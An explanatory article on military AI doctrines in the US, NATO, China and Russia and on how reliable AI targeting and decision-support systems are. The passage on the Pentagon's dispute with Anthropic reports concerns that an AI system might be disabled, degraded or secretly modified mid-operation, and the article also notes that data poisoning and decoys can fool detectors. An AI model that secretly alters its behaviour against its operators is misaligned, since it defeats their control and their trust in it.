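# Military AI doctrines and the reliability of the systems they depend on

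## What military AI doctrine is and what reliability means

Military AI doctrine is the body of published strategies, directives, principles and authoritative writings in which armed forces set out how they intend to use artificial intelligence (AI). The United States, NATO, China and Russia all have such writings, and all broadly hope that AI will bring faster target detection, faster decisions and weapons that need less human control. Engineers, testers and auditors, who work to different timetables from the doctrine writers, produce the evidence on whether AI systems can do this work dependably in combat. That evidence does not always support what the doctrine writers hope for.

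### Kinds of text

Soldiers use the word "doctrine" more narrowly. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine* (2022), from which the alliance derives all its other doctrine, defines it as "the fundamental principles by which military forces guide their actions" in support of their objectives. It is authoritative but requires judgement. Similarly, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Publications* page describes doctrine as what the forces teach and believe works best, and treats it as official advice that comes second to the commander's judgement.

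Doctrine in the strict sense should therefore rest on experience. NATO distinguishes it from a concept, which is a proposed solution to a problem that existing doctrine does not cover well. Planners test a concept in experiments, and only the parts that hold up should become doctrine. NATO compares concepts to hypotheses, many of which should not survive scrutiny. The process is slow by software standards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual for American joint doctrine, *CJCSM 5120.01D* (2025), sets out a 300-day process for revising a publication and a 100-day process for changing one.

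Formal doctrine still contains little about AI. The U.S. Air Force announced Doctrine Note 25-1, which covers AI's promises and risks, in *New artificial intelligence doctrine guides future warfighting*. But when the service released six revised publications on 1 May 2026, the summaries in its *Doctrine Quarterly* (2026) mentioned AI for only one of them, on countering weapons of mass destruction. American targeting doctrine has apparently gone further. According to Life.ru's *Пентагон доверит ИИ выбор целей для ударов в будущих войнах* (2026), a Russian news item that relays Bloomberg's account of an internal document, the revised text allows for systems in which AI initiates actions while a person watches. The reasons given in the document, the speed of future combat and the progress of adversaries, concern what the force may need and not whether such systems would work.

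Most official writing on AI is not doctrine but belongs to other genres, such as strategies and policy directives. A strategy, such as the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy, sets goals and deadlines for a future force. A policy directive gives orders to people inside the organisation. The best-known example is the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), which requires developers to test autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons realistically and senior officials to approve certain autonomous ones before development and again before fielding. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update that directive, but no revised text appears to have been public by early December.

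An ethical principle states a general standard of conduct. In 2020 the US Department of Defense adopted five, which say that its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Unofficial theory is what officers and scholars write about how future wars will be fought. It can be influential, but nobody is required to follow it.

The four powers publish different mixes of these genres. The United States publishes examples of all of them. NATO works by consensus, so its texts record what its members can agree on, and the members buy and field most of the weapons. The Chinese military does not publish its operating regulations. It uses the term "intelligentized warfare" for war in which AI is central to sensing, command and weapons, and foreign readers know its ideas on the subject mainly through white papers, textbooks and articles. Russian material is sparser and consists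 of national strategies, officials' remarks and essays in military journals. A careless comparison can easily give a colonel's essay the same weight as a binding order.

### Kinds of system

Target recognition software finds and labels objects in pictures, video or other sensor data. The standard example is Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017. Maven automatically detects and identifies objects in imagery and directs analysts to unusual activity, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 study by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

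A decision-support system finds, ranks or proposes options, such as targets or plans, for a person to decide on. Maven has also become one of these systems. Palantir's Maven Smart System gives commanders a digital map from which to run operations, and the American military uses it in every combatant command, as Bloomberg Government reported in *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026).

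An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. Just Security's July 2026 analysis *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the early example of Israel's Harpy drone, which from the early 1990s could find and destroy radar emitters by itself. A recent example is Russia's V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that flies over an area until it finds something to strike). Ukrainian intelligence describes it as autonomous, and it can reportedly choose and attack targets with no link to an operator.

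With a semi-autonomous weapon, an operator selects the target or a specific group of targets beforehand. The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on how a weapon is used as well as how it is engineered. Just Security notes that Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission by itself, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. If a commander sends a swarm of drones against a particular tank formation and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives, it is also unclear whether the drones may hunt for the tanks one by one and still count as semi-autonomous.

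Language-model agents are the newest type. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text and produces text in response to a request. An agent uses such a model to plan a series of steps and carry them out, such as searching databases or running other software. Bloomberg (2026) reported in March that Maven had integrated Claude, a language model from Anthropic, and that American forces were using the system widely in operations against Iran. This is clear evidence that a language model was used in decision support, but not that an agent acted on its own plans. GAO did find agentic AI among the Pentagon use cases it examined. The Pentagon counted 378 AI use cases of all kinds as of February 2026.

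American rules cover these types unevenly. The U.S. Department of Defense directive applies to weapon systems, so it generally doesn't cover software that only proposes targets or plans. The House Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to mission planning, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

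### Reliability and related terms

Suppose an air force has a detector, software that searches drone pictures for mobile missile launchers. It draws a box around each launcher it finds and attaches a confidence score, such as 90 per cent. Its makers trained it on several thousand pictures, then tested it on pictures they had kept out of the training, called a test set.

Reliability is the probability that the detector does its task correctly for a stated time under stated conditions. The time matters because the chance of at least one mistake grows with each picture. If a detector is right on 99.9 per cent of pictures and its errors are independent, it has only about a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 pictures without a mistake (0.999 to the power of 1,000). Real errors are rarely independent. Snow that hides one launcher probably hides the next, so failures tend to come in clusters,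 often when they do the most harm.

Reliability depends just as much on the conditions of use. The detector's operating envelope is the set of conditions in which testers have shown that it works, such as clear daylight over desert from an altitude of 3,000 metres. The U.S. Department of Defense includes the same idea in its "reliable" principle, which requires AI to have "explicit, well-defined uses" and to be tested within them.

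Robustness is how well performance holds when conditions differ from those of training and testing. Engineers call this difference distribution shift, meaning that the data a system receives in use no longer resemble the data it learned from. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) describes a target recogniser that excels in clear weather but fails in fog, and a vision system that learned mostly from desert terrain and struggles in jungle. These examples are illustrations, not test results. If every launcher in the training pictures stood on sand, the software may have learned to treat sand as a sign of a launcher.

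A detector is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about nine in ten of the boxes it marks 90 per cent contain a launcher. Calibration is separate from accuracy. A mediocre detector with well-calibrated scores can serve an operator better than a more accurate one that marks everything 99 per cent, because the calibrated scores show the operator which boxes to check.

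Adversarial vulnerability is how easily an opponent can cause errors by changing the detector's inputs or the data from which it learns. Launcher crews might drape netting over their vehicles or build plywood decoys, and a spy might slip mislabelled pictures into the training data. A good record in bad weather offers little assurance against deception because opponents, unlike fog, can search for the detector's weak points and exploit them repeatedly. The U.S. Department of Defense rightly includes jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield in its definition of failure, along with software errors and human mistakes, so a detector fooled by a decoy has failed even if its code ran as written.

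### Why accuracy on a test set is a poor guide to war

Suppose the makers report 95 per cent accuracy. Their test set held 1,000 pictures of vehicles, half of them launchers, and the detector missed 25 launchers and raised 25 false alarms. Now the air force uses it to search a region that contains 10,000 vehicles, of which ten are launchers. Even if the detector still errs on 5 per cent of each kind, it will find nine or ten launchers and raise about 500 false alarms, so roughly one alert in fifty will be real. A program that never reported a launcher would be 99.9 per cent accurate in the same region.

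Error rates will also change in war, because fighting brings terrain, seasons and equipment that were absent from the training images. Browne and Bailey argue that the usual measure of maturity, a nine-step scale of technology readiness levels, misses this problem. A system reaches level 7 when a prototype has worked in an operational environment, but an AI model can reach that level and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. Mechanical equipment typically fails in predictable and repeatable ways, so testing it under a few conditions may be enough. Browne and Bailey think statistical confidence in an AI system may require thousands of simulated sorties or test cases.

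The enemy also adapts, while a test set stays fixed. Launcher crews who discover that a detector is being used to find them will try different tricks and keep those that work. The U.S. Department of Defense directive formally accounts for this by requiring that testing provide "sufficient confidence" that weapons function as anticipated "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". This standard is demanding because someone on the test range has to play an opponent who is really trying to win.

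An average also hides how much harm different errors can do. If the detector misses a launcher, it may fire on a city, while a false alarm may send a missile into a fuel lorry or a bus. Browne and Bailey ask whether a commander should tolerate a 5 per cent error rate in ideal conditions, and their answer depends on whether the system controls a lethal weapon or only makes recommendations. The U.S. Department of Defense aims to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission. Its directive gives no number for "acceptable" and makes a senior official responsible for overseeing the minimum thresholds.

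Test scores can still help identify weak systems, since a detector that does badly on its own test set is unlikely to do better in combat. Human analysts also miss launchers, so the fair comparison is with whatever the force would use instead. But without evidence of how the detector handles new conditions and deception, its score is best read as an optimistic estimate of its performance in combat.

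### Three forms of the gap

The gap between military AI doctrine and reliability can take the form of an overclaim, an unmet requirement or missing evidence.

An overclaim occurs when a force claims more than the evidence shows. For example, a force would be overclaiming if it promised in a strategy that AI would find launchers in any weather when testers had flown only on clear days. Strategies and unofficial theory are the most prone to overclaims because they are about the future. Still, it would be unfair to read a goal for 2030 as a claim about what works today.

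A requirement is unmet when a force's practice falls short of its own standard, though the doctrine itself may be sound. If an American programme fielded an autonomous weapon built around the launcher detector after trials against parked vehicles only, the programme would be at fault, rather than the directive, which demands much more. GAO describes a milder case, in which the Pentagon identified 64 lines of effort for putting its AI principles into practice, but the responsible office still has problems with collaboration and staffing. An autonomous weapon fielded without senior review would not necessarily breach the rules, because the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive that review in cases of urgent military need.

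Missing evidence means that nobody has gathered the relevant evidence, or that those who hold it have not published it. Outsiders will find it hard to tell which. The launcher detector may have done very well in classified trials, or it may never have been through trials. Secrecy is justified to some extent, since publishing the detector's weaknesses would teach launcher crews how to hide, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the detector works. If a force publishes no tests, it has given outsiders no reason to believe that the detector works, although the lack of published tests does not show that it fails.

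## What the United States and NATO promise and require

The United States promises more from military AI than NATO does, and wants it sooner. It has also published more detailed rules on testing weapons. Those rules predate its 2026 strategy and are hard to reconcile with it, because they require developers to stop and check, while the strategy treats delay as the main danger.

### The American strategy of January 2026

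On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, signed a six-page memorandum, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026). The title uses the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The department released it as one of three coordinated memoranda on AI, data and innovation, according to *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a guide for contractors by the law firm Holland & Knight.

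Hegseth wants an "AI-first" force and expects AI to make American troops more lethal and efficient. The memorandum creates seven "pace-setting projects". The most ambitious for combat is Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution" (the kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it). Swarm Forge pairs elite units with technology companies to test new ways of fighting. Open Arsenal aims to turn intelligence into weapons in hours instead of years, and GenAI.mil gives three million civilian and military staff access to commercial AI models. Each project had six months to give its first users a demonstration.

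These are mostly goals, so they are not overclaims in themselves. Hegseth's orders about how to reach them bear more directly on reliability.

The first is that "speed wins". Hegseth tells the Chief Digital and AI Office, which runs the Pentagon's AI work, to measure how quickly each project deploys its systems and report the figures monthly. He adds that the department must accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but he does not estimate either risk or define alignment. AI researchers use the word for how closely a system's behaviour matches what its designers and users intend. If he means that, he is accepting some unintended behaviour in exchange for speed, but he could also mean agreement among the Pentagon's offices.

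Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and makes this a primary criterion for buying them. He reasons that models are "becoming smarter and more robust every day". That may well be true on average, but a new version is a different system and can do worse than its predecessor at a particular job. Testers who had measured how often an older model misreads intercepted radio messages would have to repeat the tests on its replacement, with a month at most to finish before the new model was in use.

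Hegseth writes that the department must eliminate "blockers" to data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring, among other things. He seems to count testing and certification among the obstacles, although read literally he wants to remove whatever gets in the way of testing, which might help testers. The list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and he goes on to ask officials to weigh risks as if the country were at war.

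He then creates a "Barrier Removal Board", which meets monthly and has authority to waive any requirement not set by statute. The board cannot waive operational testing of major weapon programmes, because Congress requires it by law. However, much of the Pentagon's guidance on AI is departmental policy, which the memorandum's wording allows the board to waive.

The last of these orders, under the heading "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", concerns which uses of their models companies may forbid. Hegseth says the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". He gave officials 180 days, until early July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

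The published memorandum contains no error rate or minimum standard of reliability. Hegseth does ask for figures on how much people use each system and what it contributes to missions, and he plans to use them to direct funding. Usage is a poor measure of correctness because people may rely heavily on a tool that is often wrong if its mistakes are hard to see. Mission impact would be a better measure, but the memorandum leaves the Chief Digital and AI Office to define it.

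The Department of the Air Force issued its *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* partly under the authority of Hegseth's memorandum. In it, Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, tells leaders to "dismantle barriers" and calls success "not optional".

### The case for speed

Hegseth and his colleagues see military AI as a race that will last for the foreseeable future, with private companies largely setting the pace. Hegseth describes the American advantage as computing power, capital, inventive companies and two decades of operational data that no other military can match. They argue that these strengths are worth little if they take years to reach a unit. Emil Michael, the under secretary responsible for research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

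Hegseth wants operators to get AI tools early, so that developers can gather feedback within days and release updates "faster than the enemy can adapt". He considers failure useful if it comes quickly and somebody learns from it. In the June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, the White House blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed adoption and for dependence on single vendors. It says competitors meanwhile fielded their own systems with little regard for human oversight.

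The same reasoning lies behind the Pentagon's plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command, a four-star headquarters that would bring together the military's scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that its planners aim for an initial operating capability by 1 October 2027. Hegseth named the project after Agincourt, where English archers beat a larger French army in 1415. He compared the longbow to cheap, mass-produced drones but, Vincent notes, did not mention who won the wider war.

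The argument about learning is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. A test range cannot reproduce everything an enemy will do, and a detector that was excellent in January may be useless by June if the enemy has changed its camouflage. A force that updates its software weekly could then be safer than one that tests thoroughly and updates every three years. Soldiers may also die because a tool that would have worked was fielded too slowly.

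But the argument for fast learning depends on feedback, and some errors produce very little of it. When a drone misses a tank, its operator usually sees it. When planning software recommends the wrong building, the strike may go ahead as intended and nobody may discover the mistake for weeks. Fast learning suits the first kind of system much better than the second, but Hegseth's memorandum applies the same pace to both. Fast learning also works badly for rare decisions with very high stakes, where a force cannot tolerate many failures to learn from.

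### What the older American rules demand

Hegseth did not repeal the five ethical principles that the Department of Defense adopted in 2020, and they still appear in full in its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). But he ordered the Chief Digital and AI Office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his memorandum, so it is uncertain how much the principles affect practice.

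Two of the principles bear directly on reliability. The "reliable" principle ties testing to well-defined uses and extends it over a system's entire life cycle. The "governable" principle requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour. The first is hard to reconcile with the 2026 strategy. A general-purpose model open to three million people has no single well-defined use, and testers cannot establish its reliability until someone specifies the conditions under which it will be used. A clause that permits any lawful use does not formally contradict the principle, however, because it restricts what a vendor may forbid.

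The directive is stricter and more specific than the principles, but narrower. It covers weapon systems, with or without AI, but not cyber weapons or unarmed platforms. It neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* noted, when the previous version was in force, that this phrase never appears in Pentagon policy. The 2023 revision kept that approach and added the ethical principles and a flowchart for officials. Some experts read the result as a "green light" for robotic weapons, according to Breaking Defense's *DoD’s clarified AI policy flashes ‘green light’ for robotic weapons* (2023).

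The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The phrase has no formal definition. According to Just Security, American diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that this was deliberate, because the right level depends on the weapon and the setting. An operator doesn't have to approve each shot, but someone must decide to use the weapon in a given place for a given purpose, with a fair understanding, based on testing, of what it will do.

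The testing rules apply whichever acquisition route a weapon takes. Developers must verify hardware and software and test the whole weapon under realistic conditions, including for unanticipated behaviour. They must repeat cyber tests to check that the weapon survives attacks on its networks, and show that its AI is as robust as its design requires. They must also show that they can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data, so the drafters clearly shared some of Hegseth's concern about adaptation.

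Testing continues after the first operational trials. When developers change the software, testers have to check that critical safety features still work and look for operating states the system could not previously enter. The service that owns the weapon must monitor it and call for more testing if its design or surroundings change. If a weapon contained an AI model that was updated monthly, testers would therefore have to re-test it every month. Automated tests and simulation, which the Department of Defense asks for wherever feasible, could make that workable. But a policy of monthly updates is in tension with the re-testing requirements, and the office that oversees operational testing lost much of its staff in 2025.

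At each stage, three senior officials review certain autonomous weapons. Before a weapon is fielded, they must confirm that testers have assessed it under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and that a monitoring system is in place. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, targets, environment or expected countermeasures change substantially.

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this review, as are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by firing at incoming materiel such as missiles. The 2023 text adds a similar exemption for systems that protect drones. Exempt weapons must still meet the testing rules, but no senior panel checks whether the evidence is good enough. The rules make the amount of testing needed for "sufficient confidence" depend on the consequences of an unintended engagement. This is sensible, since a missile interceptor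 and a drone that hunts for targets should not face the same threshold, but it means outsiders cannot tell whether a given weapon met a demanding standard or a lenient one.

The update the White House ordered was due in early September 2026 and is overdue. The presidential memorandum that set the deadline goes beyond Hegseth's priorities. It requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and its definition of robustness includes performance outside the intended operating conditions, which many test programmes do not try to measure. It also orders, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI in national security and plans a dedicated test range if Congress funds it.

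Congress may settle part of the matter itself. In June Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force, according to *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026). A Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026). If such rules become law, the Barrier Removal Board will not be able to waive them.

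### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" policy faced its first serious test within weeks. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had signed a $200 million Pentagon contract in July 2025 but wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

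Anthropic based its position on weapons partly on reliability. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said in a public statement on 26 February that today's most advanced AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons. He did not oppose such weapons in principle, and said the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement, but that no company would dictate how it made operational decisions.

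The Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about who should decide whether Claude was ready to choose targets by itself, but they did not openly disagree about whether it was ready. The Pentagon already had a procedure for that decision in Directive 3000.09, and Anthropic wanted a limit in the contract as well. Doubt that the Pentagon will follow its own procedure under pressure to move fast strengthens Anthropic's case, while the belief that elected governments, not suppliers, should set limits on the use of force strengthens the Pentagon's. Neither side published test results showing how well a current language model chooses targets by itself.

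The Pentagon also worried about the reliability of its supplier. A military that builds a model into its systems depends on the company to keep it running, and government lawyers argued in March that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during operations if it thought the military had crossed one of the company's limits. The June presidential memorandum turned that concern into general policy by requiring agencies to ensure that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly modify an AI system on which troops depend. The White House also ordered agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that this instruction is widely seen as a response to the dispute with Anthropic. Reliability in this sense means that the system is available when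 a unit needs it, which is a real military requirement, but an available model can still give wrong answers.

After the talks failed, the government ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a "supply chain risk". The label restricts the use of Claude by the military and by contractors on Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the measures in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two legal powers.

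The courts have so far reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that one designation was "unlawful retaliation" and saw no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products, as Kelley (2026) reported in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Her order blocked the wider campaign to make other agencies and contractors cut their ties with the company. The Pentagon is still free to stop buying Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026) explained in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*.

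On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation, two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he failed to provide the required notice and chance to respond, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). That petition appears to be the latest step. The litigation concerns the government's powers over its suppliers, so no ruling will establish how well Claude would perform in a weapon.

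### NATO's principles and Britain's rules

NATO's defence ministers adopted the alliance's first AI strategy in October 2021. The strategy centres on six principles of responsible use: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The reliability principle closely follows the American one of 2020. AI applications should have explicit, well-defined use cases, and allies should test their safety, security and robustness within those cases over the whole life cycle. NATO added a reference to certification, through its own procedures or those of its members. This gives the principle more substance, because somebody must sign that a system has met a standard.

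No common standard for AI existed. In 2022 NATO set up a Data and AI Review Board, which began work on a certification standard in early 2023 and hoped to finish it by the end of that year. When the allies revised their AI strategy in July 2024, largely because of advances in generative AI, they listed an alliance-wide "landscape" for testing, evaluation, verification and validation among the results they still wanted. They planned to use test centres affiliated with DIANA, NATO's programme for supporting defence start-ups. The network had about 180 centres in 2024, but they cover many technologies besides AI, and their existence does not mean that the allies have agreed how to test a target recogniser.

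NATO has bought AI faster than it has built this testing system. In March 2025 its communications agency signed a contract with Palantir to supply a version of the Maven Smart System to Allied Command Operations, the headquarters structure that runs the alliance's military missions. Officials described the purchase as one of the quickest in NATO's history, taking six months from stating the requirement to acquiring the system, and planned to begin using it within 30 days. They said it would help with intelligence, targeting and planning and would speed up decisions. The announcement included no accuracy figures or descriptions of trials. NATO could reasonably have relied on American experience with Maven, but those results may not carry over to a headquarters with different data, staff and procedures.

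Since members own most of NATO's weapons, the detailed rules are mostly national. In November 2024, for example, Britain's Ministry of Defence published JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, a directive that tells its staff how to put its ethical principles into practice. One of these principles, from 2022, is that AI-enabled systems must be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure", which means the people who want to use a system have to prove that it meets this standard.

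JSP 936 covers planning, data, development, testing, use and retirement. It requires teams to assess ethical risks as well as safety and security, and it makes senior officers answerable for responsible AI in their organisations. It applies to AI throughout British defence, including planning software as well as weapons. Like the American directive, it leaves the required level of performance to each project. Britain has also said it will not field weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", which is about as flexible as the American wording.

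### The American and NATO positions compared

| | United States | NATO |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed benefit | Lasting military dominance, with more lethal and efficient forces | Quicker decisions, and allied forces that can work together |
| Role of humans | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over force; the 2026 strategy adds no rule | Clear human responsibility, and the ability to disengage a system |
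| Reliability required | "Sufficient confidence" for weapons, with no published number | Safe, secure and robust performance in defined uses, with no published number |
| Proof demanded | Realistic tests against an adapting enemy for weapons; speed, usage and mission-impact figures for the 2026 projects | Life-cycle testing and certification, which members mostly carry out |

The United States and NATO use very similar language about reliability because the alliance borrowed heavily from the American principles. They differ more in what they can enforce. An American programme manager who ignores Directive 3000.09 is disobeying the department. NATO's principles are political commitments that bind a national programme only as far as its government turns them into orders, as Britain has done.

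The American directive also sets the clearer standard of proof, because it requires evidence that a weapon works against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. NATO's principle calls for robustness but doesn't mention an opponent. But the American standard covers only weapons, even though a wrong recommendation from targeting software can lead to the same mistaken strike as a weapon's own error. NATO's principles and Britain's JSP 936 do cover such software, so on paper Britain requires more evidence about it than the American directive does.

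## What Chinese and Russian sources promise and admit

China and Russia have published far less than the United States about how developers must test military AI, and neither appears to have released a counterpart to Directive 3000.09. But their officers and engineers write a great deal about AI's weaknesses, some more frankly than Hegseth did in his 2026 memorandum. Outsiders can learn what they hope for and worry about, but will find almost no test results.

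### China's official line

Chinese leaders divide military modernisation into three overlapping stages. Mechanization gave China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), modern machinery. Informatization adds networks, sensors and precision weapons, and intelligentization adds AI. Leaders expect the last stage to produce intelligentized warfare. Puranen and Kukkola (2025), in *A Eurasian Paradigm of Intelligent Warfare?*, explain that the "form of warfare" is an official category in China. Party and military leaders define it and base their strategy on it. The official form is still informatized warfare, and no official text gives a date for when intelligentized warfare will fully arrive.

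Intelligentization has become steadily more prominent in official Chinese policy. In July 2017 the government published a national AI plan that aimed for world leadership by 2030. The plan mentioned defence but detailed no military applications. Three months later Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA should speed up intelligentization, as Bresnick recounts in *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024). The government's 2019 defence white paper described war as moving towards an intelligentized form. The fourteenth five-year plan, for 2021 to 2025, directed the military to "accelerate integrated development of mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization". Xi used the word "intelligentization" three times at the next congress, in October 2022. In October 2025 the party's Central Committee repeated the five-year plan's wording almost unchanged in its proposals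 for the fifteenth plan, for 2026 to 2030.

These texts set a general direction but give few details. Bresnick found in 2024 that the PLA had released no official guidance on its concepts for intelligentized warfare, or on exactly how AI fits into them, and judged the vagueness deliberate. Puranen and Kukkola reported in December 2025 that China had still not published a strategic document on the military uses of AI. Because the PLA has no public standard of reliability, outsiders cannot accuse it of breaking its own. The Chinese gap is mostly a lack of evidence, though some theorists also overclaim.

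Chinese theorists have had plenty of room to speculate. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, formerly of the Central Military Commission, which commands the PLA, called intelligentization a "rare opportunity" to overtake competitors "on the curve". Another author wrote that *Star Wars* would "become a reality", according to CSBA's *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*. That older commentary rightly warns that such writings are not authoritative. More sober authors imagine a commander setting broad objectives and a system returning several plans to choose from.

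Some of these forecasts are so distant that nobody can test them. Puranen and Kukkola cite two Chinese scholars, Hu Zhongqiang and Sun Jianfeng, who expect AI to handle many routine tasks, such as intelligence analysis, by about 2030. They expect autonomous drones and small swarms to fight increasingly without human commanders around the 2050s, and AI to command whole formations at some unspecified later time.

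The nearer-term ideas depend more on reliability. PLA thinkers want to paralyse an enemy by striking the critical points of its military network, such as command posts and radars, and to use AI to help find them. If the software misidentifies a decoy as a radar, the PLA wastes a missile and leaves the real radar working. Such errors do more harm to a plan to win quickly by hitting a few vital points than to a plan to wear the enemy down.

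### What Chinese officers and engineers admit

Two researchers have read this literature systematically. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025) covers all of the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the *PLA Daily*, the Central Military Commission's official newspaper, printed in 2023. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, chose the year after Xi's 2022 speech. Takagi mistakenly wrote that the 2017 congress had not mentioned intelligentization. Of the articles, 132 refer to military AI, including 40 on its use in decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on operations to influence people's minds and 10 on battlefield awareness.

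Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied academic papers instead. A search of a Chinese database for papers from 2020 to 2022 that paired AI or machine learning with terms such as "weapon" and "deterrence" yielded 130 relevant ones. Bresnick read them all and concentrated on the 59 that discuss obstacles. PLA affiliates wrote 20 of these, people in the defence industry 16, and academics at civilian universities 12. The remaining 11 had other authors or gave no affiliation.

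Authors in both collections worry a great deal about data. China has not fought a war in more than four decades, so the PLA has little combat data for training weapons. Exercises supply some, but they lack the scale and intensity of battle, so software trained on them may behave differently in war. Writers from the Dalian Naval Academy complain that the military still keeps some of its data on paper. Several authors note that even data from combat would be hard to label correctly because of fog, confusion and enemy deception, so a system might learn from a picture of a decoy marked as a tank.

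The sources also describe current AI as brittle. They write that neural networks with too little training data cope badly with new situations, that opponents can fool them with altered inputs or contaminated data, and that officers may refuse to trust recommendations nobody can explain. Writers in the *PLA Daily* add that a language model can give only random answers on military subjects missing from its training data. They also fear that unmanned weapons might go out of control or start a war by accident, and that operations could move faster than political leaders can decide.

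Several of the Chinese writers Bresnick cites complain that the PLA lacks common standards for testing AI-enabled systems and that trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous. They also consider it impossible to test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face. They recommend standard datasets, dedicated test sites and tests of each component before it is connected to a larger system. A drone, for example, would have to pass tests alone and then again as part of a swarm. These proposals are sensible, and American developers would recognise most of them from their own rules, but they come from individual writers and do not bind the PLA.

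### How censorship and selection affect the evidence

Bresnick warns that Chinese authors who write about the PLA may censor themselves and that the state may remove whole publications, so the surviving papers may understate how worried experts are. To compensate, Bresnick counted recommendations as evidence of weakness. If an author urges the PLA to build better sensors, Bresnick infers that the author finds the present ones inadequate. This is a reasonable way to read cautious prose, but Bresnick may sometimes see doubt where there is none, since engineers everywhere recommend more research in their own field.

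Bresnick chose the 59 papers because they discuss obstacles, so their focus on obstacles is unsurprising. The other 71 papers should temper any claim about what Chinese experts generally think. The search terms also favoured papers on deterrence and strategic stability, whose authors tend to dwell on danger. Many of the authors have no access to secret programmes, and those who do are unlikely to describe them. Bresnick therefore makes no claim about the authors' influence or how well their perceptions match reality.

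Takagi's sample has a different bias. The *PLA Daily* represents the military leadership, so an official has probably cleared any warning printed there. This suggests that the leadership tolerates the discussion, but not necessarily that it shares the concern. Takagi also gives counts for the uses of AI but says only that "many" articles discuss its dangers, so readers cannot compare the amount of enthusiasm with the amount of doubt.

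The two studies are good evidence that knowledge of AI's weaknesses circulates among Chinese officers and engineers, but they offer little evidence of how well Chinese systems work. *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) concludes that there is too little systematic and reliable information to measure accurately how far the PLA has integrated AI into its forces.

### Whether the PLA overestimates AI

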